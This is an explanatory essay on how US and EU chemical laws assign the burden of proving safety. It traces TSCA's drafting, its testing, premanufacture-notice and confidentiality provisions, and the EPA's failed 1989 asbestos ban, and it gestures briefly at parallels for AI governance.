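# Who must prove that chemicals are safe: the US and EU laws and what they teach AI governance

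## What it means to bear the burden of proving safety

Chemical safety law governs which industrial substances companies may make and sell, and on what terms. Much of its difficulty comes from missing evidence. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011), which argues for stricter rules, reports that companies had introduced 84,000 chemicals into US commerce, with basic toxicity data for only a few thousand. Lawmakers have to decide how to treat substances that nobody knows enough about, and the United States and the European Union decided differently. The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 largely left it to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to show that a chemical was harmful before restricting it. The EU's REACH regulation of 2006 (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) required companies to supply safety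 data before they could sell a chemical.

People debating AI look to this record because AI models present a similar choice. Lawmakers can require a developer to show that its system is safe enough before it proceeds, which advocates call affirmative safety, or they can require a regulator to show that the system is dangerous. Chemical regulation provides decades of experience with both arrangements, including the ways each goes wrong.

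### Persuasion, data, standard and default

*You Prove It! Why Should I?* (Solum, 1994) separates several things that "burden of proof" means in ordinary legal usage. A party with the burden of production must bring evidence to put a question at issue. A party with the burden of persuasion must convince whoever decides, and loses if its proof falls short of the required standard, which is how convincing the proof has to be. For chemicals, the duty to persuade is the burden of proof in the strict sense, and the duty to carry out and pay for tests is the burden of producing data.

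Solum treats the burden of proof as a rule for deciding a case when the decision-maker is uncertain. In his example, an injured plaintiff claims that the defendant's carelessness caused the injury. If the jurors are certain of the cause, the burden of proof makes no difference. If they have no evidence either way, the plaintiff loses, because he had to persuade them. If the evidence leaves them somewhere in between, the result depends on the standard of proof. An ordinary civil claim must be more likely true than not, so the plaintiff also loses at exactly 50:50.

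The duty to produce evidence and the duty to persuade can fall on opposite sides. *Key Points*, a chapter summary from a US evidence textbook, gives the example of self-defence. In some jurisdictions the accused must bring evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it. Lawmakers can split the duties for a chemical in the same way, by ordering the manufacturer to run the toxicity tests but leaving the regulator to convince a court that the results justify a restriction. The company then pays for the tests but keeps selling the chemical if the results are ambiguous.

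The effect of moving the burden of proof to a company depends largely on the standard the company must meet. A legislature might require the company to show that its product poses no substantial risk, that the benefits outweigh the risks, or, as Sachs also suggests, that the product meets safety limits set in advance. He rejects a zero-risk standard, which no company could meet. A company may have to prove very little under a lax standard, while a regulator that bears the burden may be unable to meet a severe one.

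The last part of the burden is the default, meaning what happens to a product while nobody has proved anything. Until 1962, an application to sell a new drug in the US counted as approved unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered otherwise. Since then, manufacturers have still had to apply, but a new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it. Drug makers now bear every part of the burden. They run the clinical trials, have to persuade the FDA that the drug is safe and works, and cannot sell it in the meantime. Makers of new pesticides are in much the same position with the EPA.

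The default also determines who profits from delay. A company whose product is already on sale earns money while the argument over its safety continues, so it has reason to contest each study. A company waiting for permission to sell wants a quick decision, because a slow regulator costs it sales and keeps the product from customers who would have benefited.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

People who call a chemical dangerous may be referring to its hazard or its risk. Hazard is a substance's capacity to harm. Risk is the likelihood of harm, which depends on both the hazard and people's exposure, meaning their contact with the substance. Caustic soda is always hazardous because it burns skin, but it poses little risk to the public inside a sealed reactor and more in an open bottle under a kitchen sink.

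Evidence that people have been exposed to a chemical is weak evidence that it is dangerous. Even *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Liebler 2014), in which a law student argues for a stricter US system, quotes the reminder that "exposure does not equal harm" beside a list of industrial chemicals that researchers have found in human tissue. It adds that the toxicity data that could link exposure to harm have been scarce.

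The burden of proof is heavier for risk than for hazard. A laboratory can measure hazard by dosing animals or cells, but proving risk also requires evidence of exposure, which depends on what workers, builders and households do with the substance after the sale. Whoever has to prove risk can lose through a gap in either kind of evidence. Tests are also narrower than their results suggest. Wagner (2004) points out in *Commons Ignorance* that a clean result shows only that the substance did not cause a few kinds of harm, such as cancer, in one setting, such as rats eating it.

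### Existing and new chemicals

When a chemical law takes effect, thousands of chemicals are already on sale. These are called existing chemicals, and those that companies introduce later are called new chemicals. Lawmakers can hold back a new chemical with little disruption because no factory or customer depends on it yet. Pulling every existing chemical from sale until its maker had finished testing it would stop production lines across the economy, so lawmakers face strong pressure to leave existing chemicals on the market.

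The licensing system for pesticides was well established by 1984, but according to a National Research Council report from that year, cited by Wagner, toxicity testing was complete for only 10 percent of pesticide products, and 38 percent had no toxicity information at all. The gaps were particularly large among products that had been on sale before the rules became stricter.

Long use without complaints is some evidence that a chemical does not cause sudden, visible injuries. But a disease that appears decades after exposure may never lead to complaints if the people affected did not know they were exposed. A rule that exempts existing chemicals from testing can also protect an old, untested substance from competition by a safer new one, whose maker must pay for tests first.

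### Why the maker usually knows more

Manufacturers know what their products contain, including contaminants, and what waste their processes leave. They are also on site when workers develop rashes or fish die near the discharge pipe. Wagner adds that the law helps them keep this information from others. Companies can claim trade-secret protection for ingredients and test data, and inspectors need the owner's consent or a warrant to enter, except in emergencies. Her examples include Agent Orange, the defoliant that US forces sprayed in Vietnam. Its manufacturers knew that the dioxin in it could damage health, but the soldiers exposed to it and the government that bought it did not.

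Companies can hold back many adverse findings. When the EPA offered sharply reduced penalties to firms that had failed to report such findings, they handed over 11,000 studies, by Wagner's account four times as many as in the previous fifteen years.

This advantage has limits. A manufacturer has no special knowledge of what its emissions do to the global climate, as Wagner concedes, and it may know little about how a distant customer handles its product. Often it has not investigated, and Wagner, drawing on the legal scholar Mary Lyndon, explains why that can be the sensible commercial choice. Long-term tests are expensive and seldom settle the matter. Buyers cannot check a seller's claims about safety, so favorable results earn little, and once they are public, competitors selling the same substance benefit for free. Unfavorable results invite regulation and lawsuits in which the company's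 own study may be the plaintiffs' best evidence. Johnson & Johnson received 150 complaints of the more serious kind about its tampons between 1975 and 1980, and a court found that by the time of trial it had run no study of whether tampons were related to vaginal infection. Not testing can also backfire. Merrell Dow had done little testing of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and lost early lawsuits over birth defects that later research gave almost no reason to attribute to the drug.

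These facts make a good case for having the manufacturer produce the data. According to *Allocation of Burdens* (Carolina Academic Press, 2018), American courts consider who holds the evidence when they assign burdens, and they do not ordinarily make a party prove facts that only its opponent knows. In an economic analysis of civil litigation, Hay and Spier argue that courts can assign the burden to limit what both sides spend on gathering evidence. By either argument, the manufacturer should run the tests because it can run the right ones most cheaply.

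Who should have to persuade the regulator is a separate question from who should have to produce the data, because a regulator with a full set of test results no longer lacks the facts. The maker is also a poor judge of its own evidence. A.H. Robins, which sold the Dalkon Shield contraceptive device, began a two-year study in baboons after the launch. One animal in a group of eight died and three in a group of ten suffered a perforated uterus, but the company never gave the results to the medical profession. A duty to produce data therefore needs prescribed tests and officials with the time and skill to check them.

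### An illustrative calculation

As an invented example of how the rules work, suppose that 1,000 untested substances are on sale and 30 of them are seriously harmful.

Under a proof-of-harm rule, each substance stays on sale until the regulator proves that it is harmful, and the regulator can prove two cases a year. In ten years it restricts at most 20 substances, which leaves at least 10 harmful ones on sale along with all the safe ones. This is optimistic, because it assumes that officials know which substances to study. If they picked substances at random, they would have to study about 33 to find a harmful one.

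Under a compulsory-test rule, companies test all 1,000 substances and withdraw those that fail. The test catches 80 percent of the 30 harmful substances, or 24, and wrongly fails 10 percent of the 970 safe ones, or 97. The other six harmful substances pass and stay on sale. The 97 are false positives and the six are false negatives. Wagner notes that most screening tests produce false positives by design. Sachs reads TSCA as a law that prioritizes avoiding false positives.

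So the compulsory test stops four more harmful substances than the regulator could, at the price of 97 safe ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on what each error costs. Write N for the number of substances, p for the share that is harmful, s for the fraction of harmful substances that the test catches, f for the fraction of safe ones that it wrongly fails, and K for the number of cases the regulator can prove. Leaving aside the bill for testing, the compulsory test does better when one harmful substance left on sale costs society more than

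f(1 − p)N ÷ (spN − K)

times as much as one safe substance withheld. Here that is 97 ÷ 4, or about 24.

Counting time on the market changes the answer considerably. If the regulator closes its two cases at the end of each year, the harmful substances spend a total of 210 substance-years on the market over the decade. With a test at the outset, the six harmful substances that pass spend 60, and the 97 safe ones that the test blocks lose 970. By this count, the test is better if a year of harmful sales does more than about six and a half times as much damage as a year of lost safe sales.

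The share that is harmful matters even more. Holding the test and the regulator fixed gives these results over ten years:

| Harmful among 1,000 | Regulator restricts at most | Test stops, harmful | Test stops, safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | about 2 | about 100 |
| 30 | 20 | 24 | 97 |
| 300 | 20 | 240 | 70 |

If there are three harmful substances, the regulator stops them all in two years, and the test does damage with almost no benefit. If there are 300, the regulator stops only a small fraction of them. At 25, the two rules stop the same number. Below 25, the test is never the better rule on a simple count, whatever the ratio of costs.

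Toxicologists judge how well a test predicts harm with a table of true and false results, as *Are animal models predictive for humans?* describes. One figure from this table is the test's predictive value, the proportion of chemicals failing the test that really are harmful. This figure can mislead, because it can change when the test does not. In the example, it is about 20 percent in the middle row and 77 percent in the bottom row. Cooper, Saracci and Cole (1979), in *Describing the validity of carcinogen screening tests*, warned that researchers often judged a test's usefulness by its predictive value, which was not well suited to the purpose.

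The regulator's capacity and the test's accuracy can also change which rule works better. A regulator able to prove ten cases a year would prove its case against all 30 harmful substances in three years. A test that wrongly failed 1 percent of safe substances would stop about 10 of them instead of 97. Lawmakers can also combine the rules by making companies run the test while the regulator keeps the burden of proof. If officials then studied only the 121 substances that failed, about one in five would be harmful, compared with one in 33 if they chose at random. The test results would help them choose which substances to study, but they could still prove only two cases a year, so the maximum would remain 20.

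All of this assumes that someone knows what share of the substances is harmful, but nobody knows this for untested ones. Solum uses "risk" only for uncertainty that can be assigned probabilities, a narrower sense than the toxicologist's, and calls uncertainty without them "ignorance". With probabilities, a decision-maker can compare expected costs, as in the example. Without them, one can guess at the odds, choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, or choose the one whose best outcome is most attractive. Solum finds no conclusive argument for any of these as a general rule. Avoiding the worst outcome may favour keeping an untested solvent off the market, because its users could get cancer, but allowing an untested medicine, because patients could die without it.

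## The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 and its first years

Before 1976, US agencies could limit what a factory discharged into a river or what its workers breathed. But apart from special laws on products such as pesticides and drugs, the government had no way to look for a chemical's harmful effects before companies began making it. Markell's *An Overview of TSCA, its History and Key Underlying Assumptions* quotes Russell Train, who headed the EPA when the Act passed, as saying that officials did not even know precisely how many new compounds companies made each year. "Chemicals, not people, must be put to the test," Senator Pearson, one of the bill's sponsors, told the Senate in March 1976.

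### How industry shaped the text

The first draft of the Act, from 1970, would have required a company to show that a new chemical met health and environmental test standards before selling it. J. Clarence Davies, who worked for the Council on Environmental Quality, the president's advisory board, wrote the draft with the lawyer Charles Lettow. Lawyers at the Department of Commerce removed the requirement before President Nixon sent the bill to Congress in February 1971. *To Test or Not to Test* (Creager, 2021) follows the text from the 1970 draft to the final Act.

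Senator William Spong of Virginia restored premarket testing with an amendment that required the EPA to publish test protocols within a year. Producers of new chemicals would have to run the tests and wait for the agency's authorization. Train, who then chaired the Council, objected that this would overload the EPA. C. Boyd Shaffer of the Manufacturing Chemists Association, the industry's trade group, said that animal tests could delay a product by three to four years and cost $200,000, and that excessive requirements would end smaller firms' role in innovation. In 1972 the Senate passed a bill largely on Spong's lines and the House passed one without premarket testing. The two chambers could not agree on these bills or on the next pair.

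News in July 1975 that the pesticide Kepone had poisoned dozens of workers at a Virginia factory renewed pressure for a law. Supporters could also now cite the Ames test, which uses bacteria to show whether a chemical causes mutations, a sign that it may cause cancer. The test was much quicker and cheaper than dosing rodents, which made Shaffer's objection about delay and cost much weaker, at least for a first screen.

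The Ford administration made it clear that some version of the act had to pass, and a group from industry, including James O'Reilly, worked out the details with Congress. In *What REACH can teach us about TSCA*, O'Reilly (2010) recalls that "we won the key arguments over the law's terms and conditions". He adds that labour unions and two environmental groups had a small presence, while industry's team and congressional staff did most of the drafting. He was describing his own side's success 34 years later, but he is unlikely to be boasting, since he calls the result a failed statute. In another article, which Creager quotes, he says that the law's phrases were so obscure and inconsistent that its supporters were "doomed to frustration".

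Industry compromised too. According to an EPA history that Creager cites, its representatives said afterwards that they had accepted advance notice of new chemicals in exchange for lighter reporting duties. Industry also failed to get the wording it supported on the EPA's power to order tests. The Senate bill let the agency order them for a chemical that "may present" an unreasonable risk, while the House bill, which industry supported, used "may cause or significantly contribute to". Environmental Law Reporter's *In Anticipation* (1976), which compared the bills before the House voted, warned that judges would take the language of causation as a demand for facts. The Act kept the Senate's phrase.

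The House and Senate compromised on how the EPA could delay a new chemical. The Senate would have let the agency stop production with an order that took effect immediately, while the House would have required it to go to court. The Act let the EPA either propose an order or ask a court for an injunction, and Applegate (2008), in *Synthesizing TSCA and REACH*, interprets its detailed provisions as leaving the final decision with the courts.

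### The promise in section 2(b)

President Ford signed the Act on October 11, 1976. Section 2(b) of the U.S. Congress' *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1976) makes it national policy that there should be adequate data on how chemicals affect health and the environment, and that producing these data "should be the responsibility" of the companies that make and process the chemicals. Read alone, this gives companies the burden of producing data and leaves the burden of proof with the EPA. The Council on Environmental Quality took it that way and, as Markell reports, in 1977 described manufacturers as obligated to test the safety of their products.

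Two years later Etcyl Blair of Dow Chemical told a House hearing that "nowhere in the Act" did it say a manufacturer would perform certain tests. He was right, because section 2(b) says "should", and a company that ignored it broke no rule. Only the later sections could create a duty to test, and under each of them the EPA had to make a finding first.

| Provision | What the EPA had to find | If it could not |
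|---|---|---|
| Section 4: order tests | The chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or production is substantial and so is actual or possible exposure or release; existing data are insufficient; testing is necessary | The company need not test |
| Section 5(e): hold back or limit a new chemical | Information is insufficient for a reasoned evaluation, and the chemical may present an unreasonable risk or meets a similar test of production and exposure | Production may start after 90 days |
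| Section 6: restrict any chemical | There is a reasonable basis to conclude that the chemical presents or will present an unreasonable risk | The chemical stays on sale, unrestricted |

Section 2(b) also tells the EPA not to "impede unduly or create unnecessary economic barriers to technological innovation". In *TSCA Redux* (The Environmental Forum, 2010), lawyers argued that the EPA's implementation had never lived up to Congress's statements of policy, though they acknowledged that Congress had been ambitious.

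Some contemporaries doubted that the policy was sound in principle. Environmental Law Reporter saw a severe conflict of interest in asking companies to look for defects that might keep their own products off the market. It cited government audits showing that makers of insecticides and drugs tested inadequately, but conceded that independent and government laboratories also tested inadequately. Resources' *Controlling Toxic Substances*, written before the Act's effects were known, pointed to the disincentive that Wagner later described. Shell argued for keeping its pesticide dieldrin registered, but its own data helped show that the US population had been absorbing it at concentrations that raised liver cancer in a strain of mice by 30 percent.

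### Section 4 and the testing trap

The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Summary of the Major Provisions of H.R. 10318, Toxic Substances Control Legislation*, which covers an earlier House bill, describes section 4 as the mechanism for achieving the testing policy. To get toxicity data on a solvent that had been on sale for twenty years, the EPA first had to make the findings in the table. It then had to propose a rule, take written and oral comments, keep a transcript and publish its findings with the final rule. Only then did the solvent's makers have to run the tests, to the standards set in the rule. They could appoint one firm to test for all of them, and a firm that relied on a rival's results had to pay a fair share of the cost.

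To make the finding of possible risk for the solvent, the EPA needed some sign of hazard, such as a published study or a known problem with a similar molecule. It often had neither for a chemical that nobody had studied. Applegate calls this a Catch-22, because the EPA needed information on a chemical to prove that it needed more.

The Act's wording set a low bar for requiring tests. Kevin Gaynor, a legal scholar who analysed the Act in 1977, thought that a positive result in a single Ames test might be enough to justify a test rule. But companies decided whether anyone ran that cheap first test, and Wagner's account of their incentives suggests they had reason to avoid it.

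The Act also let the EPA order tests without any evidence of harm if companies made a chemical in large amounts and people might have substantial contact with it. But the agency knew little about exposure either. It did not require larger producers to report how many workers at each site were likely to be exposed until 2003, when it amended its main reporting rule.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that the EPA had used its authority to require testing for fewer than 200 of the roughly 62,000 chemicals that were in commerce when the agency began its reviews in 1979, or about 0.3 percent. The comparison is a little unfair because, as Applegate notes, most substances on the list are of limited regulatory significance. But at the same pace, the EPA would still have needed more than 350 years to require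 testing for just the 2,800 or so chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities above a million pounds a year.

Slow, expensive rulemaking helps explain this. By Creager's account, a single rule could take months or years and cost the EPA hundreds of thousands of dollars. Hostile courts explain little of it. Markell cites Mark Greenwood, who wrote in 2009 that judges had interpreted the agency's testing authority quite broadly.

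From 1979 the EPA tried to avoid the procedure by negotiating voluntary testing agreements with companies. In 1984 a federal court in New York ruled that the agency could not use these agreements in place of rules for chemicals that a government committee had designated for testing. In 1986 the EPA replaced them with consent agreements, which it believed it could enforce. These usually led to testing within a year and did not require a finding of risk or exposure, but companies had to be willing to sign. Consent agreements account for about 60 of the chemicals tested. In about 250 other cases the EPA formally decided not to require tests, sometimes because companies had supplied the data after it began the process.

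### The inventory

The Act defined a new chemical as any substance not on the TSCA inventory, a list that the EPA had to compile. Substances on the list were existing chemicals, which any company could make without notifying the agency. Congress wanted the inventory within a year, but it did not appear until June 1979. Other databases classified chemicals in incompatible ways, so the EPA used the registry run by the Chemical Abstracts Service, which gives each compound a structural formula and a number. The inventory therefore identified substances but contained no information about their safety.

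The Act authorized the EPA to review existing chemicals but set no general requirement or timetable for doing so. By 2005 the agency had internally reviewed an estimated 2 percent of the chemicals on the original inventory. New chemicals joined the inventory as soon as their makers began production, and by then about 20,000 had been added, for a total of more than 82,000. Applegate, citing the European Commission, puts existing chemicals at over 99 percent of the volume in commerce. The stricter rules for new chemicals therefore applied to only a small fraction of what people were exposed to.

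The agency's priorities also contributed. Bergeson and Engler (2026) write in *TSCA Chemical Safety* that the EPA had plenty of work and that regulating existing chemicals was not a priority. At a U.S. Senate hearing more than 18 months after the Act passed, a speaker complained that the EPA had been so slow to write regulations that it had placed no direct controls on toxic chemicals.

### Section 5 and the premanufacture notice

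A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to send the EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days beforehand. The notice gave the chemical's identity, production process, expected volume and uses, and the likely exposure of workers. The company also had to submit any test data it had and describe any other health data it could reasonably find. If it had no such data, it could leave that part empty. If the EPA took no action within the review period, the company could begin production.

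In January 1979 the EPA proposed to decide case by case which test results a notice had to include, and to treat a notice without the required information as invalid. Blair told the House hearing that the industry wanted "the invalidation concept completely removed". In 1982, under the Reagan administration, the EPA gave up trying to standardize the data and said that its published test protocols were only informal guidelines.

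Most companies sent little safety data with their notices. A 1983 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, cited by Applegate, found that about half of the notices contained no toxicity information. Michael Gough, who co-wrote the report, told the Senate that 17 percent included information on whether the chemical caused mutations. He did not think cost was the reason for the missing data, because the simplest mutation test cost $1,000 to $2,000. By 2005 the EPA estimated that only about 15 percent of notices included any health or safety test data.

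A bad result could cost a company far more than the test itself. Creager cites research in which about 20 percent of commercial chemicals tested positive for mutations, compared with 7 percent of marketed drugs, whose makers screen for them early. If every positive result had led the EPA to demand animal tests at the $200,000 Shaffer had quoted, a company that ran a $2,000 mutation test would have faced an expected further bill of $40,000, 20 times the price of the test, and the risk of years of delay. A company that skipped the test would have avoided both. The actual expected bill was lower, because not every positive result would have led to more tests. A former EPA assistant administrator recalled that nobody would abandon a major existing chemical over a positive result, though a new product with uncertain sales was easier to drop.

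Some companies may have had test results and withheld them. *Science* reported in 1976 that the industry was already using the Ames test routinely on potential products. Creager concludes that when data are missing, outsiders cannot easily tell whether companies never ran the studies or ran them and never shared the results.

Even so, the EPA achieved more with section 5 than with section 4. It could not use section 5 to make a company run tests, but it could limit production until the company supplied enough data. GAO found that companies or the EPA had acted to reduce the risks of more than 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals, about 11 percent. In over 1,600 cases companies withdrew their notices, sometimes after officials had indicated that controls were coming. The EPA issued orders on more than 1,200 others, requiring workplace controls or toxicity tests once production reached a set level.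 Companies lost sales when their new chemicals were delayed, which gave the EPA leverage it lacked over makers of existing chemicals.

The EPA's review relied on the company's own forecasts, but the company did not have to keep to them. A chemical cleared for small-scale use in sealed equipment could later go into consumer products by the ton without a second notice, unless the EPA had issued a rule defining the change as a significant new use. The agency had issued such rules for about 570 chemicals.

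### Predicting toxicity from structure

Without test results, the EPA judged most new chemicals by their molecular structure, a method called structure-activity analysis. Reviewers looked for already tested chemicals with similar molecules and used models to estimate the new chemical's toxicity and physical properties from them. They then combined these estimates with the exposure they expected from the volume and uses in the notice. If toxicity or exposure looked low, they usually dropped the chemical from further review. About 20 percent of notices went on to a detailed review.

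The method's accuracy varied with the property being predicted. In 1993 the EPA and the EU compared the agency's predictions with test data that companies had submitted in Europe. The EPA's methods were good at identifying chemicals that break down slowly in the environment but worse at identifying those that break down readily. A 2001 study by PPG Industries found that predictions for a group of polymers were highly accurate for toxicity to rainbow trout but wrong in about a quarter of cases for effects on algae growth. Predictions of general effects on human health depended on whether a suitable analogue existed.

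EPA officials told GAO that their models made cautious assumptions and probably produced more false alarms than missed dangers. They based this on limited validation studies and acknowledged that they had not validated the models' overall accuracy for regulatory use. The EPA also lacked some data that it could have used to correct false alarms and improve the models' accuracy. Companies had to report evidence that a chemical posed a substantial risk, but they generally had no duty to report evidence that an existing chemical was harmless.

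### Confidentiality claims

Section 14 let companies claim business information as confidential, which generally barred the EPA from disclosing it. Confidentiality has a legitimate commercial purpose, because a competitor who learns the identity of a new chemical can copy it. But about 95 percent of premanufacture notices contained some information claimed as confidential, and the EPA said it lacked the resources to challenge large numbers of claims.

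Congress had intended the public to see health and safety data. But the EPA could release a study without naming the chemical, and it often substituted a generic name to protect companies. Readers could then learn that some member of a family of compounds had harmed laboratory animals, but not which one or whether it was in a product at home.

The restrictions also generally kept the EPA from sharing confidential data with state agencies, which wanted it to help prepare emergency crews for highly toxic substances at local plants. The EPA could not share the data with foreign governments either, which delayed international work on the models it used to predict toxicity. Canadian law allowed such exchanges under agreements to keep the information secret. Industry representatives told GAO they would not object to a similar provision in US law if it came with strict safeguards.

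### Sections 6 and 19: restricting a chemical and defending the rule

Even if the EPA obtained good data, it had to meet the higher standard in section 6 before it could restrict a chemical. The Act did not define "unreasonable risk", but the House committee's report described it as a balance between the probability and severity of harm and the benefits society would lose through regulation. Section 6 therefore required the EPA to consider the health evidence alongside the chemical's benefits, the availability of substitutes, and the effects of a rule on the economy, small businesses and innovation.

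The EPA could choose remedies ranging from a warning label to a total ban, but it had to choose the "least burdensome" one that would protect adequately. To justify a ban, it had to explain why a label or a limit on certain uses would not be enough. It also had to hold hearings at which opponents could cross-examine witnesses, and consider whether another federal law could deal with the risk.

Section 19 allowed companies to challenge a rule in court, where the EPA had to support it with "substantial evidence" in the record. For rules of this kind, courts usually apply the looser test of whether the agency's decision was arbitrary or capricious. Applegate says the Senate bill contained the looser test and negotiations with the House tightened it, but Environmental Law Reporter's comparison described the stricter test as common to both bills.

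The journal gave the hypothetical example of a new chemical, PDQ, which the EPA bans after it causes mutations in cells in a test tube. The result is evidence that PDQ could harm people, but it doesn't prove that anyone will fall ill. If the manufacturer has already been selling PDQ, it can show the judge that it has satisfied customers and employs people. The journal predicted that some judges would give these known benefits more weight than a possible future cancer. For new chemicals with little data, it wrote, the EPA's lack of information was "likely to prove fatal" in court.

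Applegate regards the difficulty as part of a bargain in which Congress gave the EPA comprehensive authority but made it hard to use. He draws on McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, who argued that elaborate procedures favour regulated industries because the companies hold much of the information an agency needs to complete them. The Act also let a company bring its challenge in its home region. For much of the chemical industry, that meant the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas and Louisiana and overturned the EPA's ban on most asbestos products in 1991.

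## The asbestos ban of 1989 and the court ruling of 1991

The EPA chose asbestos as the test case for its powers under section 6. The mineral resists fire, and companies used it in brakes, roofing, floor tiles, cement pipe and protective gloves. People who breathe its fibers can develop lung cancer, mesothelioma (a cancer of the membrane around the lungs) or asbestosis, a serious lung disease. When the EPA proposed its ban in 1986, scientists estimated that asbestos caused 3,300 to 12,000 cancers a year in the United States, nearly all of them fatal. The EPA had decades of studies of people exposed to asbestos, which it lacked for most chemicals.

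The EPA lost in court, and it did not try to ban another chemical under section 6 of the Toxic Substances Control Act before Congress rewrote the section in 2016. Many people concluded that if the EPA could not ban asbestos, the Act set a burden of proof that nobody could meet. In *Unreasonable Risk*, Rothschild (2023) used the agency's internal records to argue that the EPA had made a poor case for a ban it could have justified.

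### Ten years of preparation

The EPA gave notice in October 1979 that it was considering rules on asbestos, and it issued the final rule in July 1989. The advocacy group EWG (2019) says the agency spent a decade and $10 million on a 100,000-page record. Senator Max Baucus also described a ten-year analysis in 2009, but he put it at 45,000 pages. Rothschild finds that politics and procedure, not scientific work, took up nearly seven of the ten years.

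From 1981 to 1983, the EPA's leaders under President Reagan tried to negotiate a voluntary phase-out with the industry. After a change of administrator, staff drafted two rules that together would have banned nearly all uses of asbestos, and in spring 1984 they sent them to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under a 1981 executive order, OMB could hold back a major rule if it judged that the costs exceeded the benefits. The asbestos industry's trade association and the Canadian embassy lobbied OMB, which held the rules well past its 60-day limit and told the EPA to leave asbestos to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets limits for workplaces. The EPA could not resume work for almost two years, until an investigation by Representative John Dingell forced OMB to give way.

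The EPA published a single proposed rule in January 1986, and hearings, comments and revisions then took nearly three years. Agency officials submitted to nine days of cross-examination. The Act's hearing requirements were partly responsible, but the agency's lawyers had not thought the Act required anything like a trial. Officials went further than the lawyers advised because they feared losing on procedural grounds.

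The delay weakened the EPA's case. In 1984 its staff estimated that a ban would prevent 2,279 cancer deaths. By 1986 OSHA had tightened its workplace limits, which relied heavily on respirators, and the estimate fell to about 1,000 cases. By 1989 several major asbestos products had left the market, and the EPA put the figure at 202.

The agency had also refused to put a dollar value on those lives, so the final rule compared a cost in dollars with a number of deaths. OMB wanted a dollar value, but EPA staff objected on principle. The Act's history gave them some support, since the House committee's 1976 report said that a formal cost-benefit analysis was not required and would not be very useful.

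### What the rule banned

The ban took effect in three stages, with later dates for products that were harder to replace. The main products at each stage, combining the court's description with that of the Los Angeles Times (1989), were:

| Stage | Production and import to end | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 1990 | Flooring felt, floor tile, roofing felt, clothing, flat and corrugated sheet, pipeline wrap, any new use |
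| 2 | August 1993 | Most brakes and other friction products, some gaskets |
| 3 | August 1996 | Replacement brakes for older vehicles, cement pipe, shingles, coatings, commercial paper |

The EPA exempted a few uses that had no good substitute, such as rocket engines and battery separators. A company could apply for a temporary waiver for a banned product if no substitute appeared in time.

The EPA estimated that the rule would cost $450 million to $800 million, depending on the price of substitutes, and save 202 lives by 2000, or about $2 million to $4 million per life. Under its 1983 guidelines, the agency valued a life at $400,000 to $7 million, so the average cost was within its range. But the cost per life varied widely between products, and this variation became central to the case.

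### Why the EPA could not go straight to a ban

Asbestos companies and their trade associations challenged the rule in the Fifth Circuit. Judge Jerry Smith wrote the opinion in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* for a three-judge panel, issued on October 18, 1991. The judges began with the meaning of "substantial evidence", the standard in section 19. It requires evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate after considering the contrary evidence in the record. An agency can meet this standard even if the evidence would also support the opposite conclusion. The EPA argued that in practice this was the same as the looser "arbitrary or capricious" test. The judges disagreed, because Congress had expressly ruled that test out.

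The judges presumed the rule valid and required the companies to show otherwise. But the EPA had to justify its finding that the products posed an unreasonable risk "no matter how regulated", and its burden was heavier for a ban than for a milder measure.

The agency had more to prove because of the "least burdensome" requirement. The judges read section 6's list of possible measures as a ladder, with a total ban at the top. The agency had to start at the bottom rather than "simply skip several rungs", work out the costs and benefits of each measure, and move up only after showing that the milder one was not enough.

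The EPA had compared only two situations, one with no further regulation under TSCA and one with no asbestos manufacture. The five versions of the ban it considered differed only in their dates. It had rejected warning labels and stricter workplace rules without calculating how many lives they would save, or at what cost. It reasoned that any measure short of a ban would leave some risk, because it knew of no safe level of exposure. The judges answered that Congress had not asked for zero risk, and that banning almost any product would make the world safer.

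The EPA had also declined to compare the ban with the use of the best available workplace controls. This made the ban look more beneficial than it was, because those controls could have prevented some of the same deaths at lower cost.

### How the court treated the EPA's numbers

The judges then examined the EPA's calculations. One dispute concerned discounting, which reduces the value of future costs and benefits because people generally prefer money now to money later. The EPA had presented some figures that discounted only the costs. The judges required it to discount lives saved as well, to make the two comparable, and accepted its rate of 3 percent. But they rejected its choice to discount from the date when a worker breathed the dust, because asbestos cancers usually appear decades later. At 3 percent, a death prevented 25 years from now counts for a little less than half a death prevented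 today, so correcting the date would have reduced the ban's estimated benefits considerably.

The judges also objected that the EPA had counted benefits over too short a period, though counting for longer would have helped the agency by raising the number of lives saved. The EPA had counted lives saved only until 2000, a period of 13 years, and described later ones as "unquantified benefits". The judges pointed out that a worker starting at the age of 20 would still be at risk more than thirty years after the count stopped. They accepted that benefits that truly cannot be measured could tip the balance in a close case. But they said the EPA could not choose a short period, leave most of the benefits uncounted, and then use them as a "trump card" to justify any cost.

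The court also rejected part of the agency's evidence on procedural grounds. After the hearings closed, the agency had adopted "analogous exposure" estimates, which inferred exposure during one activity from measurements during a similar one. These estimates accounted for almost 80 percent of the lives that the agency expected a ban on certain gaskets to save. Without them, the expected number of lives saved fell from about 32 to fewer than seven. The judges objected that the companies had no chance to comment on the method or question anyone about it.

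When the judges divided the EPA's costs by its lives saved, they got the following results:

| Product | Lives saved | Cost | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Cement pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

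The opinion gives no total cost for brakes and other friction products, but it describes the cost as low and the benefit as more than 102 lives saved. Subtracting the table's costs from the total for the whole rule leaves roughly $40 million to $90 million for these products. If that is about right, the ban on brakes cost less than $1 million per life saved, and brakes accounted for most of the benefits.

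The judges said it was not their job to decide how much society should spend to save a life. But they thought an agency willing to spend $23.7 million to save a third of a life had not seriously considered costs. In a footnote, they noted that toothpicks would kill more than a dozen people in the same 13 years, over twice as many as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save.

### Substitutes and the burden of proof

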